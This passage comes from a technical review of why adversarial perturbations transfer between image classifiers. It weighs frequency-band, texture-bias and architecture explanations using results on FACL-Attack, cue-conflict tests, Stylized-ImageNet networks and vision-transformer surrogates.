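The mask changes most frequencies much less than the noise does. If the transform is scaled to preserve the picture's length as a vector, the noise typically shifts every coefficient by about 8, including those in the middle band. The mask shifts a coefficient of 50 by at most 0.5. Only coefficients above 800, which photographs have mainly at the lowest frequencies, can change as much from the mask as from the noise. The procedure therefore disturbs the middle band almost as much as the high band.

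The second change is an extra loss term. It passes the clean and perturbed pictures to the surrogate twice, once with only the middle band and once with only the low and high bands. If z_m and z_lh are the surrogate's features for the clean picture in the two cases, and z′_m and z′_lh those for the perturbed one, training minimises

$$\cos(z_m, z'_m) - \cos(z_{lh}, z'_{lh})$$

The generator gains by altering the surrogate's response to the middle band, and loses by altering its response to the other two.

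All the generators trained on ImageNet against VGG-16, with a budget of 10. The cross-domain column gives accuracy after attack averaged over the nine classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft. The cross-model column gives the average over seven ImageNet networks, including VGG-16 itself:

| Change to the generator's training | Cross-domain | Cross-model |
|---|---|---|
| None (attack of Zhang and colleagues, retrained) | 49.73% | 24.20% |
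| Randomise the middle band | 48.17% | 22.99% |
| Randomise the high band | 47.78% | 22.79% |
| Randomise all bands | 47.24% | 21.68% |
| Randomise the low and high bands | 46.24% | 20.28% |
| Extra loss term only | 45.36% | 20.70% |
| Low and high bands randomised, plus the extra loss term | 44.05% | 19.66% |

The full method lowers cross-domain accuracy by 5.7 points compared with the retrained baseline. In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues use the baseline's published accuracy of 51.07%, which makes the reduction 7.0 points. Using both changes lowers accuracy by 1.3 points more than the extra loss term alone, about the same as the full method's standard deviation over three runs (1.25).

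Other ways of improving the same attack work as well without selecting frequencies. The attention weighting of Zhang and colleagues, which emphasises positions with strong responses, leaves accuracy at 40.65% on the same nine targets, and adding FACL-Attack lowers it to 38.46%. But adding FACL-Attack to their other variant, which randomly rescales pictures, weakens the attack, raising accuracy from 43.17% to 50.06%. The two 2025 generator methods described earlier, by Jeong and colleagues and by Nakka and Alahi, reach about 41% and don't divide the spectrum into bands either.

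### Why a better attack does not identify the band

The ablation is weak evidence that transfer depends on the middle band. If it did, randomising that band should have weakened the attack, but the attack was slightly stronger than with no randomisation. Yang and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian noise may explain this general improvement. Randomising the low and high bands was 1.9 points better than randomising the middle band, and only this part of the gain depends on the choice of band.

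Even a large difference would not establish the cause. Suppose a surrogate has a high-frequency quirk that no other network shares and a low-frequency weakness that all networks share. A generator trained on ordinary images uses part of its perturbation budget to exploit the quirk. Randomising the high band makes the quirk less reliable, so the generator puts more of its budget into low frequencies. Its perturbations then transfer better, but the middle band did not cause the improvement.

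Randomising a band can also strengthen the perturbation within that band. A generator trained on low frequencies at many strengths may learn a low-frequency pattern that works for all of them. The low band would then account for more of the transfer.

The extra loss term is more specific because it rewards changes that reach the surrogate through the middle band. It needs a control that swaps the bands, so that the loss rewards the generator for altering the surrogate's response to low and high frequencies. If that also improved transfer, the benefit would come from comparing filtered images in general. Yang and colleagues instead moved the limits of the middle band and found that the attack still beat the baseline, so the exact limits matter little.

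A direct test would filter the finished perturbation. Deleting one frequency band and rescaling the rest to the original norm would show whether transfer needs that band. Keeping only that band, rescaled to the same norm, would show whether it is enough for transfer.

### The conflicting claims side by side

The experiments link different frequency bands to transfer, partly because they test different kinds of transfer. The first three rows below cover networks trained on the same dataset or on filtered versions of it, and the other four cover transfer between domains.

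| Experiment | Target | Surrogate and budget | Measure and result | Band it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseer and colleagues: smooth the output | Ordinary ImageNet networks | Inception-v3, 16 | Fooling rate falls from 99.5% to 96.6% | High, slightly |
| Naseer and colleagues: smooth the output | Adversarially trained ImageNet networks | Inception-v3, 16 | Fooling rate rises from 69.6% to 81.7% | Low |
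| Bernhard and colleagues: train the surrogate without low frequencies | Regular network, Small ImageNet | MobileNetV2, about 8 | Accuracy after attack stays high | Low, as part of a wide range |
| Zhang and colleagues: smooth the output | CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, 10 | Accuracy after attack rises from 66.41% to 86.70% | High |
| Zhang and colleagues: smooth the output | SVHN | VGG-16, 10 | Accuracy after attack falls from 92.17% to 91.61% | None clearly |
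| Li and colleagues: smooth the gradient | Birds, 400 species | Network from another domain | Success rate rises from 22.3% to 49.5% | Low |
| Yang and colleagues: reward changes in the middle band | Birds, cars and aircraft | VGG-16, 10 | Accuracy after attack falls from 49.73% to 45.36% | Middle |

Some of the disagreement is about how the frequency bands are named. The 3 by 3 smoothing filter removes more than half the strength of waves that repeat every four pixels, and about a sixth for waves that repeat every eight. In a picture 224 pixels wide, both lie within or at the edge of Yang and colleagues' middle band. CIFAR-10 pictures hold at most 16 cycles in each direction, so if the band limits are counted in cycles per picture, nearly all the detail that smoothing removes from them is also in the middle band. A loss of transfer after smoothing is therefore compatible with the claim for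 the middle band.

The Small ImageNet result is harder to reconcile with that claim. The filter that made transfer poor removed waves of up to about 5 cycles, only slightly more than FACL-Attack's low band, which ends at 3.5. The surrogate was still trained on almost all of the middle band, yet its perturbations had little effect on the regular network. Either the middle band alone is not enough, or a network trained without low frequencies learns to use the middle ones differently. The experiment doesn't show which, because it changed both the surrogate's training and the frequencies in the perturbation.

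## Texture bias

The texture explanation of cross-domain transfer depends on how a pattern looks, which its spatial frequencies alone don't determine. Convolutional networks with a texture bias rely more on surface patterns such as fur, brick or scales than on an object's shape. If networks in every domain have this bias, a perturbation that spreads a faint false texture over an image should mislead all of them, even if their labels have nothing in common.

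### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured the bias with pictures that have the shape of one category and the texture of another. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that four ImageNet networks all labelled correctly. They merged the objects with the textures into 1,280 new pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin.

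The merging method, style transfer, represents a texture by a table called a Gram matrix. If F_i(p) is the response of a network's filter i at position p, the entry for filters i and j is

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

A Gram matrix sums over every position, so it records which filters respond together but not where. Style transfer adjusts a picture until its Gram matrices match those of the texture picture, while its feature maps still match those of the object picture.

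People and networks then sorted the merged pictures into the 16 categories. The score is n_s/(n_s + n_t), where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither are ignored. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

The architecture does not make this result inevitable. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the outlines but made the surface pattern useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, reached a shape share of 81%.

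The paper also tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that classify from small windows of the picture and cannot relate distant parts to each other. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, top-five accuracy was 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10.0% on the repainted ones. ImageNet's labels can therefore mostly be predicted from tiny patches, so a network can do well on them without learning much about outlines.

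### How one texture could mislead many networks

In ResNet-50, a faint perturbation that covers the whole picture can outweigh an object that fills only part of it, because the network averages its last feature maps over 49 positions before it computes label scores. Suppose a cat fills 12 of those positions and each adds 8 to the evidence for "cat", for an average of 1.96. A perturbation that adds only 2 to the evidence for "lizard" at all 49 positions averages 2.0, so "lizard" scores higher.

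The perturbations that generators produce are consistent with texture bias. Nakka and Alahi found that attacks on a middle layer of VGG-16 mostly cover every photograph with nearly the same circles.

If texture bias makes networks vulnerable, those with more of it should be easier to fool. The evidence is mixed. Tsuzuku and Sato added a single wave, the simplest repeating pattern, to photographs. It changed the fewest labels on GoogLeNet, more on ResNet-50 and the most on VGG-16, which is also their order from least to most texture-biased. But random noise also affected VGG-16 the most, so it may just be more fragile.

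AlexNet does not fit the order. It had the weakest texture bias of the four networks, yet Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled CaffeNet, a near copy of AlexNet, more often than VGG-16 with their universal perturbations. They computed each perturbation on the network they attacked with it, so the comparison measures vulnerability to repeating patterns, not transfer.

Style transfer in the cue-conflict test replaces the cat's fur with elephant skin, whereas an adversarial perturbation with a budget of 10 leaves the fur in place and adds a faint pattern on top. A network that relies more on texture than on shape might therefore still classify the perturbed image by its fur.

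### Training data and augmentation

Networks from different domains could share a texture bias because of their architecture, their images or their training. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that architecture matters least. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of large letters made up of small copies of another letter, labeled by either the large letter (the shape) or the small one (the texture). Both networks learned the shape at least as accurately as the texture.

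The training recipe had a much larger effect. Developers usually train on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the photograph. A small crop from a photograph of a dog contains fur but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues trained on central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape share rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

They then kept random crops but altered half of the training pictures, adding one change after another. The table separates the shape share into the two numbers behind it:

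| Training of ResNet-50 (changes accumulate) | Shape share | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
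| Changes applied to three-quarters of the pictures | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The last two networks follow shape more often than texture, although they were not trained on any repainted pictures. Hermann and colleagues also found that the later layers of ImageNet networks contain more information about shape than the networks' answers reflect.

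These results change the prediction for transfer. If the bias depends on the training recipe, two networks can share it without sharing weights or images, because both developers trained on small random crops. If the attack exploits texture, a developer who used large crops and heavy distortion would have a less vulnerable classifier.

### The dispute over the test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the standard conclusion. They object that style transfer copies colour and pieces of shape along with texture, and that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons, which may have steered them towards shape. They also point out that the merged pictures have the false texture on both the object and the background, which gives texture more weight in a network that adds up evidence over all positions.

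That last objection makes the test less useful for measuring how networks recognise ordinary objects, but it matters less for explaining perturbations, since they cover the background too.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both the pictures and the score. When they asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The score is the share of shape matches among all shape and texture matches, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises anything. A network that matches the shape on 8% of pictures and the texture on 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%.

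Restricting the labels a network can give also affects its measured texture bias. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks matched the shape on 4% of the pictures and the texture on 21% when they could give any label. When Kim and colleagues restricted the labels, the networks matched the shape on 20% and the texture on 30%. From these averages, shape would account for about 16% of the shape and texture matches with unrestricted labels and 40% with restricted labels.

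Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a different question, namely how much accuracy a network loses when one kind of information disappears. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. To damage shape they cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them, with a 3 by 3 grid for the overall outline and a 6 by 6 grid for the shapes of parts. To damage texture they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but tries to keep edges. Retained accuracy was:

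| | Shuffled 3 by 3 | Shuffled 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

Shuffling the squares of the finer grid reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by nearly three-quarters. A network that classified by texture alone should have lost little accuracy, since every square keeps its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, such as the parts of an object, and that modern training reduces this reliance.

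However, shuffling squares in a 6 by 6 grid puts ten false lines across the picture, and a network may fail because of those lines. Burgert and colleagues checked that shuffling leaves texture intact by measuring local contrast and high-frequency strength, and shuffled pictures scored 1.000 on both. But they capped both measures at 1, so any extra detail from the false lines could not show up.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, replied that blurring and shuffling may destroy different amounts of useful information, in which case the losses are not comparable. They built a common scale from hand-made image features. For each set of pictures they compute the ratio J of the spread between categories to the spread within them. The damage from a transformation is then

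$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. They also replaced the shuffled squares with a smooth warping of the picture, which leaves no seams. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that the networks depend more on texture than on shape.

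The warping may matter more than the common scale. When Jiang and colleagues tested one fixed setting of each transformation, without matching them for damage, ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping. Three of the other four networks also kept more accuracy under warping, so matching the damage did not reverse the order in most of the networks. The scale is also imperfect because Jiang and colleagues fitted it to the same 800 clean photographs that set the baseline. Categories look more separable on the pictures used for fitting than on others, and almost any alteration would reduce that advantage.

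Whether these networks appear to rely more on shape or texture thus depends on how the experimenter damages the shape. The answer matters less for transfer, because a perturbation could repeat fragments of shape, such as curves or corners, as easily as fur or brick, and a network that relies on local fragments of either kind would be vulnerable. The dispute does weaken the claim that texture bias is a fixed property of convolutional networks, and with it the expectation that classifiers in all domains must have it.

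### X-rays, satellite pictures and other domains

Burgert and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 networks for different kinds of images. Networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Medical networks depended more on colour, though this varied between datasets. Smoothing away texture moderately reduced their performance on tissue and blood-cell images but had little effect on retinal scans and skin lesions. Smoothing reduced performance most in networks for satellite and aerial images, probably because classes such as fields and housing are themselves textures.

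If a repeating pattern works by exploiting reliance on texture, it should therefore harm a satellite classifier more than a retinal one. But the comparison measured reliance on texture by smoothing images and did not test perturbations, so it doesn't show which classifier is more susceptible to an added pattern.

Chest X-rays seem to be the hardest case for the hypothesis. They consist mostly of smooth shading and soft-edged ribs, with little of the repeating pattern found in fur or brick. Yet in the fully cross-domain experiment of *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, generators trained on X-rays against the pneumonia detector ChexNet changed more predicted labels for ImageNet images than random noise did.

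This is only slight evidence against the hypothesis. At a budget of 10, the X-ray generator beat noise by more than a few points only on VGG-19. At a budget of 16, it beat noise by 28 points on VGG-19, but still by only about 9 points on ResNet-50 (34.5% of labels changed, against 25.8% for noise) and DenseNet-121 (31.8% against 23.3%).

A generator can draw texture even though X-rays lack it. Its output depends on which patterns activate the surrogate, and ChexNet started from ImageNet weights, so it may have kept filters for textures that don't appear in lungs. A perturbation that transfers without a repeating pattern would be a stronger objection to the hypothesis.

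The other generators in that experiment behaved much as the hypothesis predicts. Against the same surrogate and at a budget of 16, a generator trained on comics changed 51.8% of ResNet-50's labels and one trained on paintings changed 47.5%, far more than the X-ray generator. Comics and paintings have more varied surfaces than X-rays, but they also share outlines, colours and middle-layer responses with photographs, so the ranking does not show that texture is the cause.

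Another comparison counts against the hypothesis. On photograph collections, Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch depended more on texture and colour than networks fine-tuned from ImageNet, so the networks trained from scratch should be easier to fool with a false texture. In the medical experiments of Minagi and colleagues, the skin-lesion and X-ray networks trained from scratch were harder to fool, although networks for medical images may not follow the pattern found on photographs.

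### Changing the bias and measuring transfer

The most informative experiment changes a network's texture bias and then measures how well perturbations transfer to or from it. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues did this within ImageNet in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2019). They took ResNet-50 networks from Geirhos and colleagues, trained on photographs, on Stylized-ImageNet, or on both, and computed a universal perturbation for each at a budget of 10. They tested these perturbations, and others from VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, on every network.

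They report the share of photographs that the target misclassifies. Subtracting it from 100% gives accuracy after attack, which is easier to compare because the networks differ in clean accuracy:

| Surrogate | Target trained on photographs | Target trained on both | Target trained on stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 76.1% | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| VGG-19 | 49.9% | 61.3% | 55.4% |
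| DenseNet-121 | 34.0% | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 7.5% | 36.7% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-50, both | 13.1% | 8.3% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-50, stylised pictures | 43.5% | 30.1% | 7.6% |

The VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 rows support the hypothesis most clearly. DenseNet-121's perturbation lowered the photograph-trained target's accuracy by 42 points and the stylised target's by 10. VGG-19's perturbation lowered them by 26 and 5 points. Perturbations from ordinary ImageNet networks do much less damage to a network that has learned to ignore texture.

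The rest of the table is harder to reconcile with a shared texture bias. All three ResNet-50s fell to about 8% when the perturbation was computed on the network itself, so shape bias gave no protection. Co and colleagues conclude that stylised training changes which features a network is vulnerable to but does not remove the vulnerability.

Transfer between the photograph-trained and stylised networks was also uneven. The photograph-trained network lost 33 points under the stylised network's perturbation, while the stylised network lost 8 under the photograph-trained network's. A perturbation can therefore considerably harm a texture-biased network even when the surrogate mostly ignores texture.

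The best surrogate was the network trained on both collections. Its perturbation made VGG-19 misclassify 78.9% of photographs and DenseNet-121 70.5%, compared with 68.2% and 59.3% for the surrogate trained only on photographs. If texture bias were the only weakness the networks shared, reducing it in the surrogate should have weakened the attack. Co and colleagues suggest that the mixed training produced more general features.

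Further training on photographs alone undid much of the protection. After this extra training, the network that had learned from both collections fell to 18.1% under the perturbation from the photograph-trained network. These results include no comparison with random noise. Co and colleagues also optimised the perturbations on the same 50,000 validation photographs they used for testing, which probably makes all the perturbations look stronger than they would on new pictures.

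Cosgrove and Yuille (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, come somewhat closer to a cross-domain test because their surrogate has a different task. It is an edge detector, a network that estimates for each pixel how likely it is to lie on an edge. They computed a perturbation for each picture at a budget of 16 and tested it on two ResNet-50 classifiers:

| Aim of the attack on the edge detector | Trained on photographs | Trained on photographs and Stylized-ImageNet |
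|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 75.6% | 74.1% |
| Increase the detector's error | 46.2% | 41.0% |
| Remove edges everywhere | 45.5% | 51.8% |
| Add edges everywhere | 35.0% | 48.8% |

Shape bias helped most against the attack that added edges everywhere, which is the closest of these attacks to covering a picture with a false texture. The more shape-biased network, trained on both collections, lost 25 points, while the other lost 41. But the attack that merely increased the detector's error hurt the more shape-biased network more. Cosgrove and Yuille infer that this attack damages shape. This reasoning is circular, because the only evidence that the attack damages shape is that it hurts the network that relies more on shape.

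A simpler version of the edge-adding attack left the photograph-trained network with 37.2% accuracy. Shuffling the perturbation's pixels, which controls for its size, raised accuracy to 71.4%, so the arrangement of the changes matters far more than their strength.

The edge detector began as an ImageNet-trained VGG-16, so even here the surrogate and targets have training on ImageNet photographs in common. No experiment appears to have changed a network's texture bias and then attacked it with perturbations from another domain. A simple version could use existing networks. A generator trained on X-rays against ChexNet could be tested on the ResNet-50s trained on photographs and on stylised pictures, with noise of equal norm as the baseline. Shape-biased surrogates for X-rays would be harder to build, because nobody knows in advance which surface patterns in a lung are incidental and which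 are signs of disease.

### Adversarially trained networks

*An Extended Study of Human Like Behavior Under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, 2023) and other studies have found that adversarial training reduces texture bias. Perturbations also transfer less well to adversarially trained networks. These two findings alone do not establish that the networks resist attacks because they rely on shape.

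Training on stylised pictures gave ResNet-50 a strong shape bias, but the resulting network was as vulnerable to its own universal perturbation as the ordinary one. Results are slightly better for attacks on single pictures. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on both photographs and stylised pictures kept more accuracy under such an attack than one trained on photographs alone. However, Burgert and colleagues cite work suggesting that stylised pictures may improve robustness for reasons unrelated to shape. Gavrikov (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization*, likewise notes that adversarial training and shape bias go together, but that more shape bias does not seem to be the solution.

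*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* finds that adversarially trained networks are less sensitive to texture and favour low frequencies and low resolution. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that individual units in such networks are generalists that detect low-level features, rather than specialists in shape or texture. A network can thus give more shape-based answers without containing more shape detectors. Any of these changes could explain why perturbations transfer less well to adversarially trained networks.

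Results on surrogate networks are another problem for the texture hypothesis. Springer and colleagues found that perturbations computed on networks trained to resist very small perturbations transfer better than those from standard networks. If these mildly trained networks are also less texture-biased, a shared dependence on texture cannot explain why their perturbations transfer.

### Texture and high frequency

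Many experiments on texture are also experiments on frequency. Burgert and colleagues define texture partly by its high-frequency variation, and one of their two measures of texture is the share of a picture's strength above 11 cycles across the picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that covers anything that repeats more often than about every 20 pixels, so most of FACL-Attack's middle band counts as "high". When blurring a picture lowers accuracy, the result supports the texture and frequency explanations equally.

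The texture and spatial-frequency explanations differ for coarse textures and sharp outlines. A row of five bottles across a picture is a texture in the sense Geirhos and colleagues use, because its statistics are roughly the same everywhere. But the pattern repeats at a low frequency, so mild blurring would barely affect it. A black silhouette on white has a lot of high-frequency content along its outline but no texture.

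Training can also reduce a network's reliance on texture while apparently increasing its reliance on fine detail. The stylised ResNet-50 follows shape far more than the ordinary one and outperformed it under almost every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried, including noise and contrast changes, but blur disturbed it more. They suggest that paintings contain unusually strong high frequencies and that the network came to depend on them. If transfer depends on high frequencies, this network should be more vulnerable than the ordinary one to finely detailed perturbations. If transfer depends on texture, it should be less vulnerable. Perturbations from VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 transfer weakly to it, which supports the texture explanation unless those perturbations were mostly low-frequency, which Co and colleagues did not measure.

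Cosgrove and Yuille's pixel-shuffling control cannot separate the effects of frequency and pattern either, because shuffling pixels changes both. A cleaner control would keep the strength of every wave in a transferred perturbation but move each wave to a random position. A honeycomb treated this way turns into cloudy noise with the same frequencies. If the altered perturbation fooled an unseen network as often as the original, the frequencies would be enough to explain the transfer. If it did no better than noise, the network would have to be responding to the pattern itself.

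## Vision transformers as a test of the explanations

Nearly every network in the experiments so far is convolutional, so they can't show whether transfer depends on convolution. Vision transformers use almost no sliding filters. If a perturbation transfers between a transformer and a convolutional network, the cause must be something both kinds of network share, such as their training images.

### How a vision transformer works

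ViT-B/16, a standard model, cuts a 224 by 224 picture into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by learned weights, the same for every patch, and the result is a list of numbers called a token. The network adds information about each patch's position and one extra token, the class token, which usually supplies the final label. Twelve blocks then update the tokens by attention. In each block, learned matrices turn token i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, and the token's new content is a weighted sum over all tokens j:

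$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

where d is the length of a query. Suppose there were only two tokens to draw on, an eye and a patch of sky, and the scaled products of an ear's query with their keys were 2 and 0. The ear's token would take 88% of its new content from the eye and 12% from the sky. Every patch can draw on every other patch in every block, whereas a 3 by 3 filter combines only neighbours. The patch step amounts to a layer of 16 by 16 filters that move 16 pixels at a time, and no small sliding filters follow it.

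### What each explanation predicts

If texture bias is specific to convolutional networks, a false texture should have little effect on a transformer, and adversarial perturbations should transfer poorly between the two kinds of model. If the bias comes mainly from the training recipe, as Hermann and colleagues found, transformers trained on the same small crops should have it too.

If the shared-filter explanation is right, a perturbation fools a transformer only to the extent that the transformer's tokens respond to the same pixel patterns as the surrogate's filters. The tokens may respond to some of the same patterns, since a patch 16 pixels wide can contain a curve or a piece of fur.

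If small filters make convolutional networks sensitive to high frequencies, as Ortega Caro and colleagues argue, 16-pixel patches should make vision transformers sensitive to lower ones. Fine stripes that disrupt a convolutional network should then have less effect on a transformer.

Copied weights can't explain transfer between a convolutional network and a plain transformer, because the convolutional network's weights don't fit the transformer. Both may still have learned from ImageNet.

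### What is known about the premises

The architecture does not determine whether a transformer is biased towards shape or texture. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* cites a comparison of two ways of training transformers without labels. Transformers trained to match altered versions of a picture captured overall shape better, while those trained to fill in hidden patches concentrated on local texture. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' results on convolutional networks.

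The main evidence on frequency is Ortega Caro and colleagues' finding that perturbations for vision transformers contain more low frequencies than those for a ResNet-18. But dividing the picture into patches does not rule out sensitivity to fine detail. If the picture is 14 patches wide, a wave with u cycles across it advances by u/14 of a cycle from one patch to the next. Waves of 4, 18 and 60 cycles therefore change from patch to patch in the same way, because whole cycles make no difference. They differ only inside the patch, where the learned weights determine how strongly each one registers. The frequencies a transformer is sensitive to therefore depend partly on training, as they do in convolutional networks.

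The features of vision transformers and convolutional networks are harder to compare, because transformers have tokens instead of feature maps. The transfer results give indirect evidence of whether the features are similar.

### Transfer between the families on ImageNet

Wu and colleagues measured transfer in both directions, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 10. They tested six convolutional networks and five transformers. Their figures give these average fooling rates:

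| Surrogate | Attack | Six convolutional targets | Five transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Naseer and colleagues | 80.5% | 20.1% |
| DenseNet-169 | Naseer and colleagues | 85.9% | 41.0% |
| DenseNet-169 | Zhang and colleagues | 83.9% | 22.9% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | Naseer and colleagues | 84.7% | 63.6% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | Zhang and colleagues | 34.5% | 13.2% |
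| Two ViT-B/16, trained without labels | Wu and colleagues | 91.7% | 63.6% |

Perturbations from convolutional surrogates lose half to three-quarters of their effect on transformers, as both the texture and the filter explanations predict. The prediction fails in the other direction, where a ViT-B/16 surrogate, attacked through its label scores with the 2019 method, fooled convolutional networks about as often as a DenseNet-169 surrogate did. Perturbations can therefore transfer to convolutional networks from a surrogate without sliding filters.

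The low rates on transformers may also mean that these transformers are harder to fool with any perturbation. The comparison doesn't include rates for random noise, which would help check this. Rates also varied among the targets. Convolutional surrogates fooled Swin-B, MaxViT and PiT-B on 6% to 27% of photographs, but Visformer and LeViT on 29% to 70%. Visformer and LeViT begin with ordinary small convolutions, which fits the filter explanation, but MaxViT has convolutions in every block and was among the hardest to fool.

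The patch grid may affect transfer. Wu and colleagues also tested Mixer-B/16, which cuts the picture into the same 16-pixel patches as ViT-B/16 but has no attention. A standard gradient attack on ViT-B/16 fooled Mixer-B/16 on 65.2% of photographs, compared with an average of 42.9% for the five transformers. PNA, an attack that ignores the gradient through the attention weights, raised the transformers' average to 47.2% but lowered the convolutional networks' average from 43.1% to 41.3%. Part of that gradient therefore seems specific to the surrogate.

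### An attack on self-supervised transformers

The attack of Wu and colleagues, called dSVA, trains one generator against two transformers that learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. DINO learned to give different views of a picture matching outputs, and MAE learned to reconstruct hidden patches. The generator minimises

$$\lambda\,\cos\big(F_D(x)\odot S_D,\;F_D(x')\odot S_D\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\cos\big(F_M(x)\odot S_M,\;F_M(x')\odot S_M\big)$$

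Here F_D and F_M are features from DINO and MAE, and λ is 0.5. S_D and S_M weight each patch by the attention it receives from the class token, averaged over the block's attention heads. This is Zhang and colleagues' feature-disruption objective with transformers in place of a convolutional network. Wu and colleagues also multiply the weights by 100, which does not change cosine similarity.

They varied which features the generator disrupts. Queries worked best for MAE and keys for DINO, and a block's complete output was the worst choice for both. Across layers 1 to 11, counting from zero, transfer tended to rise with depth up to layer 10 and fell at the last layer. Nakka and Salzmann found middle layers best in convolutional surrogates, so middle layers are not always the best ones to attack. However, the transformer sweep used ImageNet targets. Zhang and colleagues' best layer moved towards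 the input as the target domain became less like ImageNet, and the same could happen in a transformer.

Varying λ partly tests the texture explanation. Transfer improved as the weight moved from DINO alone towards an equal mix with MAE, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that networks favour fine texture. But transfer was best near the middle of the range, so the shape-oriented DINO features also contributed. MAE alone beat DINO alone by 4.6 points on convolutional targets and 2.2 on transformers. The gain on transformers suggests that convolutional networks are not the only ones that rely on texture.

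### From transformers to other image domains

Wu and colleagues then tested the generators on the specialised and small-picture classifiers that Zhang and colleagues had used. All of the named targets are convolutional, so this is a test of transformers as surrogates. The average fooling rates at a budget of 10 were:

| Surrogate | Birds, cars and aircraft: three ResNet-50 targets | Birds, cars and aircraft: six other targets | Four small-picture collections |
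|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, attack of Zhang and colleagues | 71.9% | 43.2% | 30.9% |
| DenseNet-169, attack of Zhang and colleagues | 90.4% | 56.8% | 22.9% |
| DINO | 47.4% | 53.9% | 18.2% |
| MAE | 46.7% | 54.3% | 16.5% |
| DINO and MAE | 64.2% | 72.6% | 21.4% |

Across all nine specialised targets, the two transformers together reached 69.8%, compared with 68.0% for DenseNet-169, the best convolutional surrogate. This gain of 1.8 percentage points is much smaller than the average gain of about 6% across domains that Wu and colleagues report.

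The averages combine very different results for different targets. DenseNet-169 was 26 points better than the transformers against ResNet-50 classifiers, but 16 points worse against the other six, which have SENet-154 or SE-ResNet-101 backbones. Those two designs rescale each feature map according to its average over the whole picture. This loosely resembles attention, in that distant parts of the picture affect each other, but it is only a guess that this explains the difference. The results do show that the surrogate's architecture still matters when the domain changes. Similarly, VGG-19 was the best surrogate on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the targets are VGG-like networks.

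The results for the specialised classifiers count against a strict texture explanation. On that explanation, MAE, the surrogate chosen for its sensitivity to texture, should have done better than DINO against convolutional targets. The two did equally well with the attention weights, and without them DINO led by 57.4% to 39.7%. The weights helped MAE by 12 points, hurt DINO by 6 and made almost no difference to the two together, so they are not what makes the attack work across domains.

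Wu and colleagues attribute DINO's result on SVHN to its sensitivity to shape, since house numbers are shapes. But DINO's best rate there was 12.88%, against 12.79% for DenseNet-169, a lead too small to need an explanation.

Without attention weights, taking patches every 8 pixels instead of every 16, so that they overlapped, raised the combined attack's average on small pictures from 23.5% to 25.9% but lowered it on the specialised classifiers from 70.2% to 57.5%. Patch spacing evidently affects which domains a perturbation transfers to. Nobody measured the perturbations' frequencies, so the result can't confirm that they moved to a different frequency band.

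### Preserving outlines inside the generator

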